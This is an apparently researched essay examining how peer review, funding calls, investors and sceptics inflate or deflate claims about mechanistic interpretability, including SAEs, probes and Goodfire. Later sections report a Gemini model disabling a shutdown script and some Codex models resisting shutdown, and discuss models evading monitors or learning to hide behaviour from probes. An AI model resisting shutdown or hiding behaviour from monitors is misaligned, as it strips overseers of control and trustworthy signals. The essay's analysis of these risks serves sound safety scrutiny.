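"Random" slightly overstates the third version, which matched the ordinary SAE on interpretability. Its directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but each could still have a cosine of 0.6 with some other direction useful to the SAE, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. Two random directions in the smaller of the two models tested, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. The result still counts against the measures, because they hardly changed when what the SAE could learn was severely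 restricted. It deserves some extra weight because Korznikov had proposed a new SAE design the year before, and such designs depend on these measures to show that they are an improvement.

Probes have the same weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a trained network with many random copies of it. If $k$ of $B$ random copies score at least as well as the trained network, the probability of so good a result by luck is estimated as

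$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random copies are enough to reach the conventional 5% threshold, since a network that beats all of them gets a p-value of $1/21 \approx 4.8\%$. The paper's experiments used 100. Probes on BERT, an older language model, easily beat guessing at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. A random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and words like "terrible" are often enough to classify it. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

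A third experiment retested the well-known finding that language models hold something like a map of the world, because a probe can read a place's latitude and longitude from its name. Much of this information was already in the model's representation of the words before its layers processed them. The later layers of the trained model still did significantly better than random layers. The finding therefore held up, but those layers' computation accounted for much less of it than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

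*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that even when researchers judge interpretability by whether it helps with real tasks, a test without a control, such as a random network's score, can mislead in the same way. This is true when researchers test a method alone, but much less so when they compare it with a strong baseline. When Google DeepMind's linear probe beat its SAE probes on new jailbreaks, the team learned which to use without needing a random network.

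The proposal also exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them. This exemption covers an auditor who uses a feature's label as a lead, but not a paper that presents the same label as a finding.

Many SAEs contain features that are active on more than 10% of all words, even though the method is supposed to keep most features inactive. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that these features, which look like artefacts, reflect real computation, and it identifies some that track a word's position in the text. The paper describes the matter as an open question "up until our work". One study rarely settles a question, but a more modest description would probably have impressed reviewers less.

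### What reviewers catch

Peer review has a poor record of demanding controls that a field has not yet adopted. In the 2010s the most popular way to explain an image classifier's answer was a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that influenced it. In 2018 researchers randomised the classifier's weights and found that some of these maps still looked plausible. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a similar problem with early probing papers, which lacked proper baselines. Many of the methods later appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Reviewed papers exposed both problems, so the system did correct itself, but only after reviewers had accepted years of work without these controls. The field then had to discover the need for them again with SAEs.

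Some weaknesses would escape even a careful reviewer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a tiny network with two internal parts, A and B, which both copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and can publish A as the circuit. Another researcher can do the same for B. Neither has made an error that a reviewer could find by checking the experiment, and asking for the smallest circuit that works doesn't help, because the two are the same size. A more useful test is to force A to 1 when the input is 0. This changes the output, which an explanation that mentions only B fails to predict. In a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations.

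Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research on its own site, in a series called Transformer Circuits, where no outside reviewer decides what appears. Publishing there gave Templeton and colleagues room for frank caveats that a conference's page limit might have forced them to cut. However, a reviewer might have made them move the caveat about safety to the front, though no reviewer could have rerun the experiments.

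Other researchers can build on results as soon as a company posts them on its site. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Anthropic's promising SAE results of 2023 prompted a flurry of follow-up papers, so academics were building on the method well before Heap and colleagues tested its scores on larger random networks. The outside commentators on the J-space paper prompted new analyses, as good reviewers do, but Anthropic had chosen them and they could not stop publication. Anthropic's staff also publish through ordinary peer review. Some of them co-wrote the survey of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues, which appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025.

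Forums such as LessWrong don't require a post's claims to be approved before publication, but readers can publicly object within hours. Such objections led Casper to concede part of his complaint about Anthropic's publicity. Forums also suit unfinished and disappointing work, such as the reversal of the early SAE probing results. However, commenters are better at challenging arguments than at finding mistakes in code they have not run, and they may not know the older literature. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research before mid-2023 circulated on forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only meetings, and many academics working on the same problems did not know it existed. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication altogether because they feared it would help others build more capable models.

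Workshops sit between a forum and a conference. The call for papers in *Mechanistic interpretability workshop happening at ICML 2024* invited negative results and position pieces, which are hard to publish elsewhere. Because ICML is one of the main machine-learning conferences, the workshop gave young researchers a respectable place to report that something had not worked. The 2026 edition is non-archival and accepts work at any stage, according to *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026). Acceptance there suggests that a paper is worth reading but is only weak evidence that its claims are correct.

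### Resistance from other academics

Academia can also push estimates of interpretability's usefulness down. Amodei complains in a footnote to his 2025 essay that the field sometimes meets "substantial cultural resistance" from academics. His example is a report that ICML rejected a very popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability "on seemingly pretextual grounds". He qualifies the report with "If true" and doesn't name his source.

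The workshop's dates fit the first half of the story. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for the 2026 meeting, lists two earlier editions, at ICML 2024 and NeurIPS 2025. The series had no edition at ICML 2025. But a rejection needs no special explanation. In 2025 the organisers of ICLR, a comparable conference, accepted 40 of 122 workshop proposals because they had 40 rooms. Showing that ICML's reasons were a pretext would require the reviews, and neither the workshop's organisers nor the conference has given an account that would settle the question.

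Hostility to the whole subject also seems unlikely, because ICML hosted a different workshop, Actionable Interpretability, in 2025, and the mechanistic interpretability workshop returned to ICML in 2026. The NeurIPS edition in between drew more than 600 people. Still, some people doubt that the research is useful. *Is interpretability for control or for science*, an attendee's account of the Actionable Interpretability workshop, describes a question to the panel premised on the idea that outsiders often consider the research "not that useful". One panellist replied, facetiously, that there was no need to convince anyone to join.

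Potts takes such doubts more seriously in the essay he wrote that August. Some critics tell him that nobody can understand neural networks in any meaningful sense. He replies that people designed and built these systems, which are closed and deterministic, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. He adds that biologists have not given up. This is a good reason to try, but it doesn't guarantee success, because a deterministic system can still lack an explanation short enough to be useful. The critics, however, have no evidence that understanding these systems is impossible, and they are dismissing scientific findings along with the larger claims.

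Other critics invoke the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods with more computing power tend to beat methods with human knowledge built in. Potts denies that interpretability has to lead to building in human knowledge. Researchers who studied how language models keep track of word order found limits in the original scheme and replaced it with ones that scale better, without writing any human knowledge into the model. The new schemes helped make today's very long inputs possible.

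He is less convincing when he responds to the criticism that interpretability has not improved AI. He gives some specific examples, including a 2013 image classifier that its inventors improved with the help of an early explanation method. But he also argues that all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave, and that even informal analysis of this kind counts as interpretability. Under that definition, almost any researcher who looks carefully at a network before improving it is doing interpretability. Interpretability can then hardly fail to be useful, and the argument doesn't help a developer decide whether to pay for SAEs.

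Potts calls safety the hardest-hitting objection. He thinks recent gains in safety have come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and sound software design. His example is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering to its users in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it with further training and a new system prompt, as far as is publicly known without needing to find a circuit. He writes that he would have been convinced that interpretability and safety belonged together if interpretability had played a real part. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year is closer to the success he wanted, although it exposed a weakness in a test and did not repair the model.

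Potts would rely on adversarial behavioural testing in the near term if he were responsible for judging a model's risks, and he would invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. He advises the field to "diversify away from AI safety". This advice is surprising if a sentence about safety makes a paper look more important. It probably does for readers who already worry about AI, but a sceptical colleague may see another promise the field has not kept.

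### What counts as mechanistic

Interpretability's apparent usefulness depends partly on whose work the word covers, and researchers disagree about what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses. The strictest covers only research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model, and a looser one covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural. "Mechanistic" can mean work by the community that grew up around AI safety and Anthropic's papers, whatever its methods, or all research on interpreting AI.

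Chris Olah introduced the word "mechanistic" in 2020 to distance his work on image models from saliency maps, in which confidence was falling. The distinction made sense for image models. But when his followers turned to language models, they met a community of academics who had been studying neurons, attention and probes for years. Nanda wrote in a 2022 guide to the field that mechanistic work "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. Jacob Andreas, a language-processing researcher, suspected the difference was mainly one of "social network".

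Saphra and Wiegreffe have a stake in this dispute, since both published in the older field and cite their own papers among the precedents. But they asked Olah and Nanda for comments, and they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also explain that many researchers from the older field now use the "mechanistic" label because students ask for it and there are grants for it. An academic can therefore attract students and funding by describing much the same research in a new way, which makes the mechanistic approach look more widely adopted than it is.

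Whether an experiment counts as a success for mechanistic interpretability can depend on how the field is defined. Google DeepMind's linear probe for harmful requests counts under the looser technical definition because it reads a model's activations. It doesn't count under the strict definition, because a probe finds a correlation rather than a cause. It counts under the narrower cultural definition because Nanda's team built it. A supporter can therefore include the probe to argue that the field is useful, and a critic can leave it out to argue the opposite, without either misreporting the experiment.

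## What funders and investors ask interpretability to promise

An academic may start calling their research "mechanistic" because grants are available for it, and funders usually describe what they hope a grant will achieve. Suppose a researcher studies how language models represent rare words, and a foundation announces that it wants tools for detecting deception. The researcher applies, adding truthfully that a method for finding rare features might one day find a feature for deception, and wins the grant. In the final report, the researcher describes the work as "progress towards detecting deception", and the foundation cites that progress when it expands the programme. After two rounds of funding, a possibility sounds like a result, even though nobody has lied.

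Outsiders can document only parts of such a chain. Funders publish their calls and often name the people they fund, but applications and final reports, where the wording would change, mostly stay private.

### Reverse-engineering in 2021

In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for AI alignment projects costing up to $1 million and lasting up to two years. Interpretability was one of four research directions. At the foundation's request, Chris Olah described this direction in *Interpretability* (Olah, 2021). He called for work towards reverse-engineering trained networks into algorithms that people can understand, so that auditors could catch safety problems nobody had thought to test for. He compared this to the way programmers find unexpected faults in ordinary software by reading the code.

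Proposals needed a "plausible path to giving a full mechanistic understanding of neural networks". Olah's suggested aspirational goal was to fully understand one modern network. One way to prove that understanding would be to write the network's weights by hand from theory, without consulting the original. He acknowledged that this was far off. Researchers had covered about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, and the largest circuit anyone had reverse-engineered had about 50,000 parameters.

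Olah didn't ask applicants to compare their methods with a baseline or to report negative results. This is understandable for the scientific goal, since there was no simpler competing method for reverse-engineering a network, but there were other ways to pursue the safety benefit. As evidence that interpretability can reveal unexpected problems, he cited an analysis of CLIP, a model that links images with text. The analysis found neurons related to topics including religion, pregnancy and mental health. A baseline would have been a team of testers with a longer list of attributes to check for bias.

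He also recommended that beginners look for new features and circuits because the research risk is low and they can "reliably find new interesting features." That is good advice for someone learning a method, but the low risk also means a grantee could nearly always report success, whether or not the work had made progress toward an audit.

The foundation had good reason to ask Olah, who knew the subject better than almost anyone. But he was also the field's most prominent advocate, and he was setting the standard for its proposals while expecting most of the good ones to resemble his own earlier work on circuits. He openly listed as a benefit that fully understanding a network might make society much more willing to invest in this research, which is the last link of the chain. Paul Christiano replied to Olah enthusiastically, especially about studying small parts of models without worrying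 too much about scale.

Open Philanthropy reported awards of about $14.5 million in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) and later put the total at $15.7 million. Five of the 23 recipients on the later list worked on interpretability, but the foundation doesn't say how much of the money they received.

The foundation funded at least one of them again, giving Northeastern University another $562,128 over two years for David Bau's research on interpreting large language models. It described this grant as following its 2022 support. Shah had already noted in *Four technical topics for which Open Phil is soliciting grant proposals* that successful applicants might later be invited to apply for larger and longer grants. The record doesn't show what Bau reported between the two grants or whether it influenced the renewal. A funder would also renew a grant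 because the research was good.

### Baselines in 2025

By 2025 the foundation was less impressed with interpretability. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) announced about $40 million over five months for 21 areas of technical safety research. The foundation wrote that real-world applications of interpretability "have so far been limited", and that it knew of few cases in which interpretability methods outperformed black-box ones, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. This is the closest it came to publicly explaining why it changed what it asked for.

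Open Philanthropy's detailed guide, *TAIS RFP* (2025), requires anyone proposing to apply interpretability to compare it with the strongest black-box baseline available. It cites an experiment in which steering with SAE features did no better than prompting at reducing bias. For probes that monitor a model, the baseline is the model itself fine-tuned as a classifier if there are plenty of labelled examples, or a prompted model if there are few. A probe that loses to the baseline can still be worth having if the two together do better than the baseline alone.

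The foundation was less demanding about failure. It expected many of the safety goals on its list to be beyond current techniques and welcomed research into why, but only as a "nice-to-have". Its criteria would give researchers credit for setting out to study a failure, but did not require them to publish one they found by accident.

| | 2021 call | 2025 call |
|---|---|---|
| What interpretability should achieve | Reverse-engineer networks so that auditors can catch unanticipated problems | Beat or improve on other methods at realistic tasks; basic research also eligible |
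| Money | Up to $1 million per project; $15.7 million awarded across all directions | About $40 million planned across 21 areas; grants typically $50,000 to $5 million |
| Baselines | Not required | Required for applications and for monitoring with probes |
| Negative results | Not requested | Studies of failure welcome, not required |

Seven of the 21 areas came under "model transparency", but only one of them, practical applications, was among the foundation's eight favourites. Six of the other seven favourites were about provoking, preventing or containing bad behaviour. The foundation did not divide the $40 million among the areas in advance, so this ranking reflects its preferences rather than its spending. It also kept some of the 2021 ambition on a smaller scale, by offering to fund people who fully reverse-engineer toy networks.

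The foundation acknowledged that its choice of areas was biased towards those its evaluators knew. It set a high bar for new, more transparent model designs because the topic had an intellectual appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and because its staff might not be able to tell useful proposals from useless ones. A funder in that position has to rely on people in the field, who have their own interest in how proposals are judged.

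The 2025 call also shows how applicants come to use a funder's terms. They began with a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation warned that it might ask them to connect their proposals to its two motivations: keeping AI agents of roughly human ability under control, and developing safety techniques that still work on superintelligent systems. This is a reasonable request from a safety funder, but a researcher who wants to study a tiny network may then have to explain what it has to do with superintelligence. 300 words also leave little room for caveats.

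### When funders want less ambition

In 2021, an applicant needed to propose a path to fully understanding models, while in 2025 the same applicant could do better by promising to beat prompting at one task. Someone whose beliefs had not changed could have written both proposals, so researchers' shift to smaller claims may partly reflect what funders will pay for. Their earlier claims may also partly reflect what funders wanted, rather than sincere optimism.

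Asking for baselines is mostly an improvement, because it makes inflated claims harder to sustain. It is a disadvantage for open-ended auditing, where interpretability has some of its better results but fair comparisons are hard to design. Not all of the foundation's other interpretability areas required a baseline, which limits this problem. But the foundation also set a high bar for "new moonshots" in aligning superintelligent systems, which discouraged at least some of the most ambitious proposals.

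Other funding has moved towards ambitious uses. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's philanthropy, ran a pilot programme only for interpretability. Its *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for new ways to detect and mitigate deceptive behaviour in models. But "deception" has several meanings, and applicants have an incentive to use the word for a model that researchers told to lie as well as for one that deceives people without being told to.

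### Government programmes

Breaking Defense reported that the White House wrote in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and wherever lives are at stake. The White House evidently did not share Andreessen Horowitz's view that the black-box problem was solved.

The plan called for a research programme on interpretability, control and robustness at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to IAPS, an AI policy institute, it also included these subjects in the forthcoming national plan for AI research. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, has argued that the government should go further and favour interpretable AI in its purchasing, especially for high-stakes uses. That could change claims more than any grant, because every company selling AI to the government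 would want to call its product interpretable. Purchasing officers would need a way to test whether it was.

DARPA runs the programme that followed, AI Forge, with the National Science Foundation and CAISI, the government's centre for AI standards. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams, asks for "operational interpretability" that helps people anticipate failures and oversee a system in use. Researchers must measure how well their methods work on benchmarks relevant to a mission. DARPA also warns that automated explanations may be fluent but unfaithful, and may lead people to trust a system too much. The guide includes no budget.

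DARPA uses "interpretability" to cover much more than mechanistic interpretability. Two of its five interpretability challenges are to trace the causes of a failure without access to the model's internals and to evaluate AI systems that do scientific research. Some teams that win interpretability money may therefore never look inside a model. A supporter who cites the programme as proof that the government is betting on mechanistic interpretability would be overstating the case.

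DARPA's aims also overlap only partly with the safety goals that Olah described. A tool that tells an officer when a system's output is unreliable would satisfy DARPA even if it could never find a hidden goal. DARPA does want tests for deception, but it lists them under the category of control.

AI companies helped to choose these priorities. DARPA held a workshop in January 2026 with eight leading developers and chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and says that they reached a consensus on the challenges. DARPA also says it wants to make the research attractive enough for companies to invest in it themselves. It made sense to include the companies because they know a great deal about where their models fail. But universities will now compete to answer questions that the developers helped to write, using computing power and models that the programme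 provides. A team that doubts whether interpretability can meet these challenges would have to say so in an application to a programme founded on the hope that it will.

### How much money there is

Estimates of total spending are poor. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* puts the total at $75–150 million a year in one place, and at $50–100 million and $10–100 million elsewhere on the same page. The highest range comes with a table of annual budgets for Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and universities, but the table cites no source for these budgets, and they add up to $60–100 million. The total reaches $150 million only if it includes all of a $50 million investment in Goodfire, an interpretability company, as if Goodfire would spend everything in a year.

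The wiki's staff numbers have a similar problem. The rows add up to between 105 and 175 people, but the listed total is 150 to 200. The wiki also credits Anthropic with extracting more than 34 million interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, although most of those features were dead. None of these totals is reliable enough to support an argument that the field gets too many or too few resources.

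Individual sums are more reliable, and they suggest that investors now matter more than foundations. Torrence reported in *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* that Goodfire has raised $209 million in total, about five times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend on all 21 areas of its 2025 call.

### What Goodfire promises

A foundation can fund research for the knowledge alone, but a venture capital firm needs its stake in a company to become worth much more than it paid. Goodfire's first large round, in 2025, raised $50 million. *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Menlo Ventures as the lead investor and Anthropic among the others. Anthropic put in only $1 million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report that draws on the technology publication The Information. This was Anthropic's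 first direct investment in another startup.

Anthropic's name was probably worth more to Goodfire than its money. In a statement for the funding announcement, Amodei called mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Longterm Wiki quotes the same words as an assessment of the field, without mentioning there that they come from an investor's endorsement. It does what the invented foundation did at the start, using a sentence written to support an investment as evidence for the research.

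Goodfire promised customers that its Ember platform would give them "direct, programmable access" to a model's internal thoughts. Judging by the evidence about SAEs and steering, this promise was exaggerated.

Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, doesn't mention Ember or SAEs and puts more weight on results. Goodfire says it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability in training, and found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying a biological model. These claims are easier to check than claims of access to a model's thoughts, so commercial pressure can also improve claims. But Goodfire doesn't say in the announcement how far ordinary training would have reduced hallucinations for the same effort,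 which it would need to do to show an advantage over baselines.

Goodfire promises much more for safety. Its mission is to "specify exactly how AI behaves" in a way that carries over to new situations, and it expects interpretability to reveal how models will act in situations nobody can reproduce in a test. Goodfire reasonably calls this an ambitious goal. But its next paragraph begins "That is the value that we provide", and a customer could easily conclude that the company already sells this ability.

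A product can be excellent without supporting a safety claim. Imagine a bank whose chatbot gives a million answers a year, of which 10,000 are wrong. A monitor that catches 90% of the errors leaves 1,000, and the bank should be delighted. Now suppose the chatbot also tries ten times to send customers' passwords to an outsider, and the monitor has the same 90% chance of catching each attempt. The chance that at least one gets through is

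$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 65\%$$

If the bank shuts the chatbot down the first time it catches an attempt, the risk falls to 10%, because a leak then happens only if the monitor misses the first attempt. So safety also depends on how people respond to a warning. The 10% figure holds only if theft is as easy to detect as an ordinary mistake, which is doubtful if the model is trying to hide it. Customers can judge a product by its average benefit over many uses, but a safety claim has to hold in rare cases, possibly against a model that is trying to defeat the tool.

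### Training on what interpretability finds

Goodfire's plans for training have put it on one side of a dispute. It argues that developers now train models on data and watch summary measures, mostly without knowing what the models learn or why, and that interpretability could give more precise feedback. For example, a model that guesses correctly produces the same text as one that knows the answer, so a developer who rewards only the text will reward guessing, but the two models may differ internally.

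Amodei raised the same objection about brain scans. Suppose training rewards a model whenever a probe detects no hallucination. The model can earn the reward by hallucinating less, or by representing its hallucinations in a way the probe no longer detects. In the second case, the developer has a worse model and a probe that shows no problem. Christiano had considered this in his *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP* in 2021. He didn't know whether interpretability would ever withstand such pressure from training, but he thought that many uses in training would create less of it, and that the research was valuable anyway as a source of early warnings.

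People disagree partly because they have different behaviours in mind. Developers can check for hallucinations by comparing answers with known facts, so they would notice if the probe had stopped working. They could also keep a second, differently built probe out of the training and see whether the two still agree. With deception, developers may have no reliable answers to compare with, and they might not notice that a probe had stopped working. Halving hallucinations is therefore a reason to use the method on hallucinations, but only weak evidence that it would be safe to use on deception.

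Financial incentives favour the optimistic side, because customers get a better model immediately, while whoever audits the model later has to deal with a probe that no longer works reliably. But the two sides do not divide neatly by company. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, Anthropic's head warned against training models on the output of interpretability tools, and its researchers have since trained a model by reshaping its J-space.

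### A supplier as assessor

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke to Goodfire several times about buying the company, The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. The price they discussed was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation. According to IT之家, Goodfire's managers thought that staying independent and selling to several developers might be worth more in the long run.

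OpenAI's interest is better evidence of usefulness than a venture capital firm's, since OpenAI had a specific problem and could judge the technology for itself. That interest still doesn't show that Goodfire's tools would have prevented the breaches, and a company under that much pressure may pay a lot for a chance of solving its problem.

OpenAI and Goodfire found another way to work together. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire would be one of four outside organisations to assess its models from inside the company. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training to help with debugging and alignment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They will publish findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes the job closer to a supplier's than an auditor's. In *OpenAI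 Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi praises the choice of all four organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI, which recently considered buying it and could become one of its largest customers. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, owns a small part of Goodfire. OpenAI's rules for the assessments cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which should help prevent favouritism towards either company but are less likely to address Goodfire's interest in its own methods. If Goodfire's researchers find that ordinary monitoring catches everything their tools catch, publishing that result would help safety but lower the value of what Goodfire sells.

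## Pressures to understate what interpretability can do

Goodfire needs people to think highly of interpretability, but others gain when estimates of its usefulness fall, so sceptical claims need the same scrutiny as enthusiastic ones. A researcher with a competing method may get money and staff that would otherwise have gone to interpretability. A researcher who has publicly abandoned a method looks wiser each time it fails again. Inside a company, a quick practical result is also easier to defend than an attempt to understand a network completely.

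### Google DeepMind gives up its main bet

Google DeepMind's interpretability team is the most useful case because its members repeatedly lowered their own estimates of what interpretability can do during 2025. In March, Smith and colleagues announced that the team would put less effort into fundamental research on SAEs, which had occupied it for much of 2024. They called their poor results on harmful requests disheartening, but said these results alone did not justify the change. Other groups had also found SAEs disappointing for probing, steering and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). SAEs had beaten proper baselines only a few times, mostly in niche settings with simple concepts. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they outperform other methods.

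The team's conclusion was mainly about priorities, and it went about as far as the evidence supported. The field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if they were going to transform everything else interpretability researchers want to do. Since this now looked unlikely, Smith and colleagues speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested". They denied that SAEs were useless, still recommended them for exploring mysterious failures, and said they might return to working on them if someone made progress on the main flaws.

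Sam Marks, first author of the hidden-objective study, thought the team had chosen a poor test. He argued that even if an SAE split every activation perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might do no better on new jailbreaks than an ordinary probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on few concepts. He preferred tests in which a person reads the feature labels and decides which features a classifier may use. He had helped develop a technique of this kind, so he had an interest in the matter. But he was also harsher than the team about some of the failures. He thought people should lower their opinion of interpretability as a whole when a method unrelated to it beats an SAE.

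A commenter in the same thread raised the related problem that a model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from the human one. The linear probe learns the human concept from labelled examples, whereas an SAE might find the model's version. The SAE would then do worse at detecting what people call harmful, but it might be better at predicting when the model will refuse. Nanda replied to Marks that his change of mind rested on many results. He added that he would have accepted an SAE probe that did slightly worse than a linear probe, but that a large gap suggested the SAE had failed to find the right concepts.

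### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

In May 2025, partly in response to Amodei's essay of the month before, Nanda argued in a personal capacity that neither interpretability nor any other current line of research is likely to produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent AI. He criticised the common argument, which he had once believed, that people must read a deceptive AI's thoughts to be sure of it because it can fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts. He now thought that interpretability also fails the standard used to reject behavioural tests. Its tools miss things, and nobody has a true account of a model's thoughts to check them against. Signs of deception are important evidence, but an investigator who finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

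Sceptics can also overstate the claim they reject. Nanda set out to refute the claim that interpretability is the *only* reliable way to detect deception, then decided on a closer reading that Amodei had not explicitly said this. He changed the framing and apologised.

Nanda still sees interpretability as a useful layer of defence, especially if it fails in different cases from the other layers. Suppose a second model that reads transcripts misses 10% of deceptive acts and a probe misses 40%. If their misses are independent, both miss the same act only 4% of the time:

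$$0.10 \times 0.40 = 0.04$$

If the probe misses everything the second model misses, adding the probe catches nothing more. Nanda tentatively suggested a 99.9% chance of preventing catastrophe as a standard of high reliability, and a 4% miss rate is 40 times what that standard allows. Five independent safeguards that each missed 25% would barely meet it, since $0.25^5 \approx 0.1\%$. But safeguards that the same people build for the same model rarely fail independently.

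Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours that July, introduced the conversation by warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead". He also reported that Nanda had moved from expecting a low chance of an enormous success to expecting a high chance of a medium one. The two can have the same expected value, as with a 5% chance of a benefit of 100 and a 50% chance of a benefit of 10. Nanda told Wiblin he wasn't sure that the expected value of joining the field was much lower than he had thought a few years earlier. Anyone who remembers only the warning will come away with a lower estimate of the field's value than Nanda's.

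### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had moved from reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability, which judges work by its success on safety-relevant tasks, whatever the method. It moved partly because models had improved enough for researchers to study behaviour that had been mostly theoretical a year or two before, such as models recognising that they are being tested. The team also thought that near-complete reverse-engineering remained far off, and that the field's practical successes had come from very incomplete understanding. It had been frustrated by its work on SAEs, where it spent months improving how accurately they reconstructed activations without learning whether this made them more useful.

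The team asked for more pragmatic work "on the margin" and did not call for ambitious research to stop. Nanda was blunter in a talk the day after he published the announcement. Discussing the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, he said that the field's pursuit of near-complete understanding had been "basically fucking useless" and that subtracting the difference between two prompts was what had worked. This understates the audit's results, because SAE features had done about as well as the subtraction. The talk dropped some of the written post's caveats, just as public accounts of Anthropic's research dropped the caveats in that research.

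The team expected people to suspect that it was trying to prove itself useful to Google. In an appendix of common objections, it replies that it has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term impact and genuinely thinks this is the best approach. It adds that people outside the leading AI companies, including Stephen Casper, Buck Shlegeris and Jacob Steinhardt, have argued for much the same thing.

Outsiders cannot check the first part of this answer, and it addresses only deliberate salesmanship. A team with complete freedom can still drift towards work that its employer values, because such work brings computing power and the goodwill of colleagues. The second part is better evidence, because if people with no job at Google to protect reached the same view, Google's interests are not needed to explain it. Those interests may still have made the team quicker to adopt it.

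A more revealing test would be a case in which safety and Google's interests conflict. Misuse probes that take little compute serve both. A 2025 investigation comes closer to a conflict. Researchers on the team examined why a Gemini model sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished some maths problems. They concluded that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. The conclusion suited Google, but the team had tested it. Nanda told Wiblin that the resistance fell to zero when the prompt made clear that shutdown came first. Another group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so the explanation may not cover every model.

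### Whether lower claims show candour

Nanda told Wiblin that he wants decision-makers to believe the safety team when something really is alarming, and gave this as a reason to tell them when an alarming demonstration turns out to be harmless. Similarly, a team known for admitting that its research methods failed will be more persuasive when it announces a success. This makes a reputation for candour valuable, and people can earn one by admitting things that do them little harm.

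The March 2025 admission went against the team's interests. The team had spent most of a year on SAEs, released a large set of them to the public, and chosen a task on which it expected them to do well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports similar results and says its researchers "really wanted SAEs to win!" People have little reason to exaggerate the failure of their own work, so these reports deserve a lot of weight.

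In March, the finding that SAEs did worse than simple methods was an embarrassing result for the team. By December, the team had a new approach to promote and was inviting others to adopt it, so the old approach's failures reflected well on its judgement and partly served as an advertisement. The experiments were as good as before, but the fact that this team was reporting them no longer made them much more credible. To show the same candour now, the team would have to publish a case in which its pragmatic methods failed and slower, more ambitious work succeeded.

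A researcher can honestly report that a method failed and be wrong about why, or about whether it will still fail in five years. Smith and colleagues concede that it is extremely hard to tell the fundamental flaws of SAEs from the fixable ones.

### The argument from complexity

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) go much further than anyone at Google DeepMind. They argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, in which vast numbers of weak interactions produce behaviour that nobody can work out from the parts. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

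Hendrycks and Hiscott's most specific argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can use only a short explanation, perhaps a kilobyte, which is a billionth of the size. If a text that short captured what the model does, engineers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. A summary can keep the main patterns, but it loses the unusual cases, and they point out that these are often where the danger is.

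This is a strong argument against any short and complete explanation of a whole model. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, which defends the field, grants that understanding AI completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. The argument is much weaker against explanations of a single behaviour. For example, the explanation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown fits in one sentence, and it correctly predicted what would happen when the prompt changed. The researchers found it by reading the model's written reasoning, so it isn't a success for mechanistic interpretability, but it does show that a very large model can do something for a reason that people can understand.

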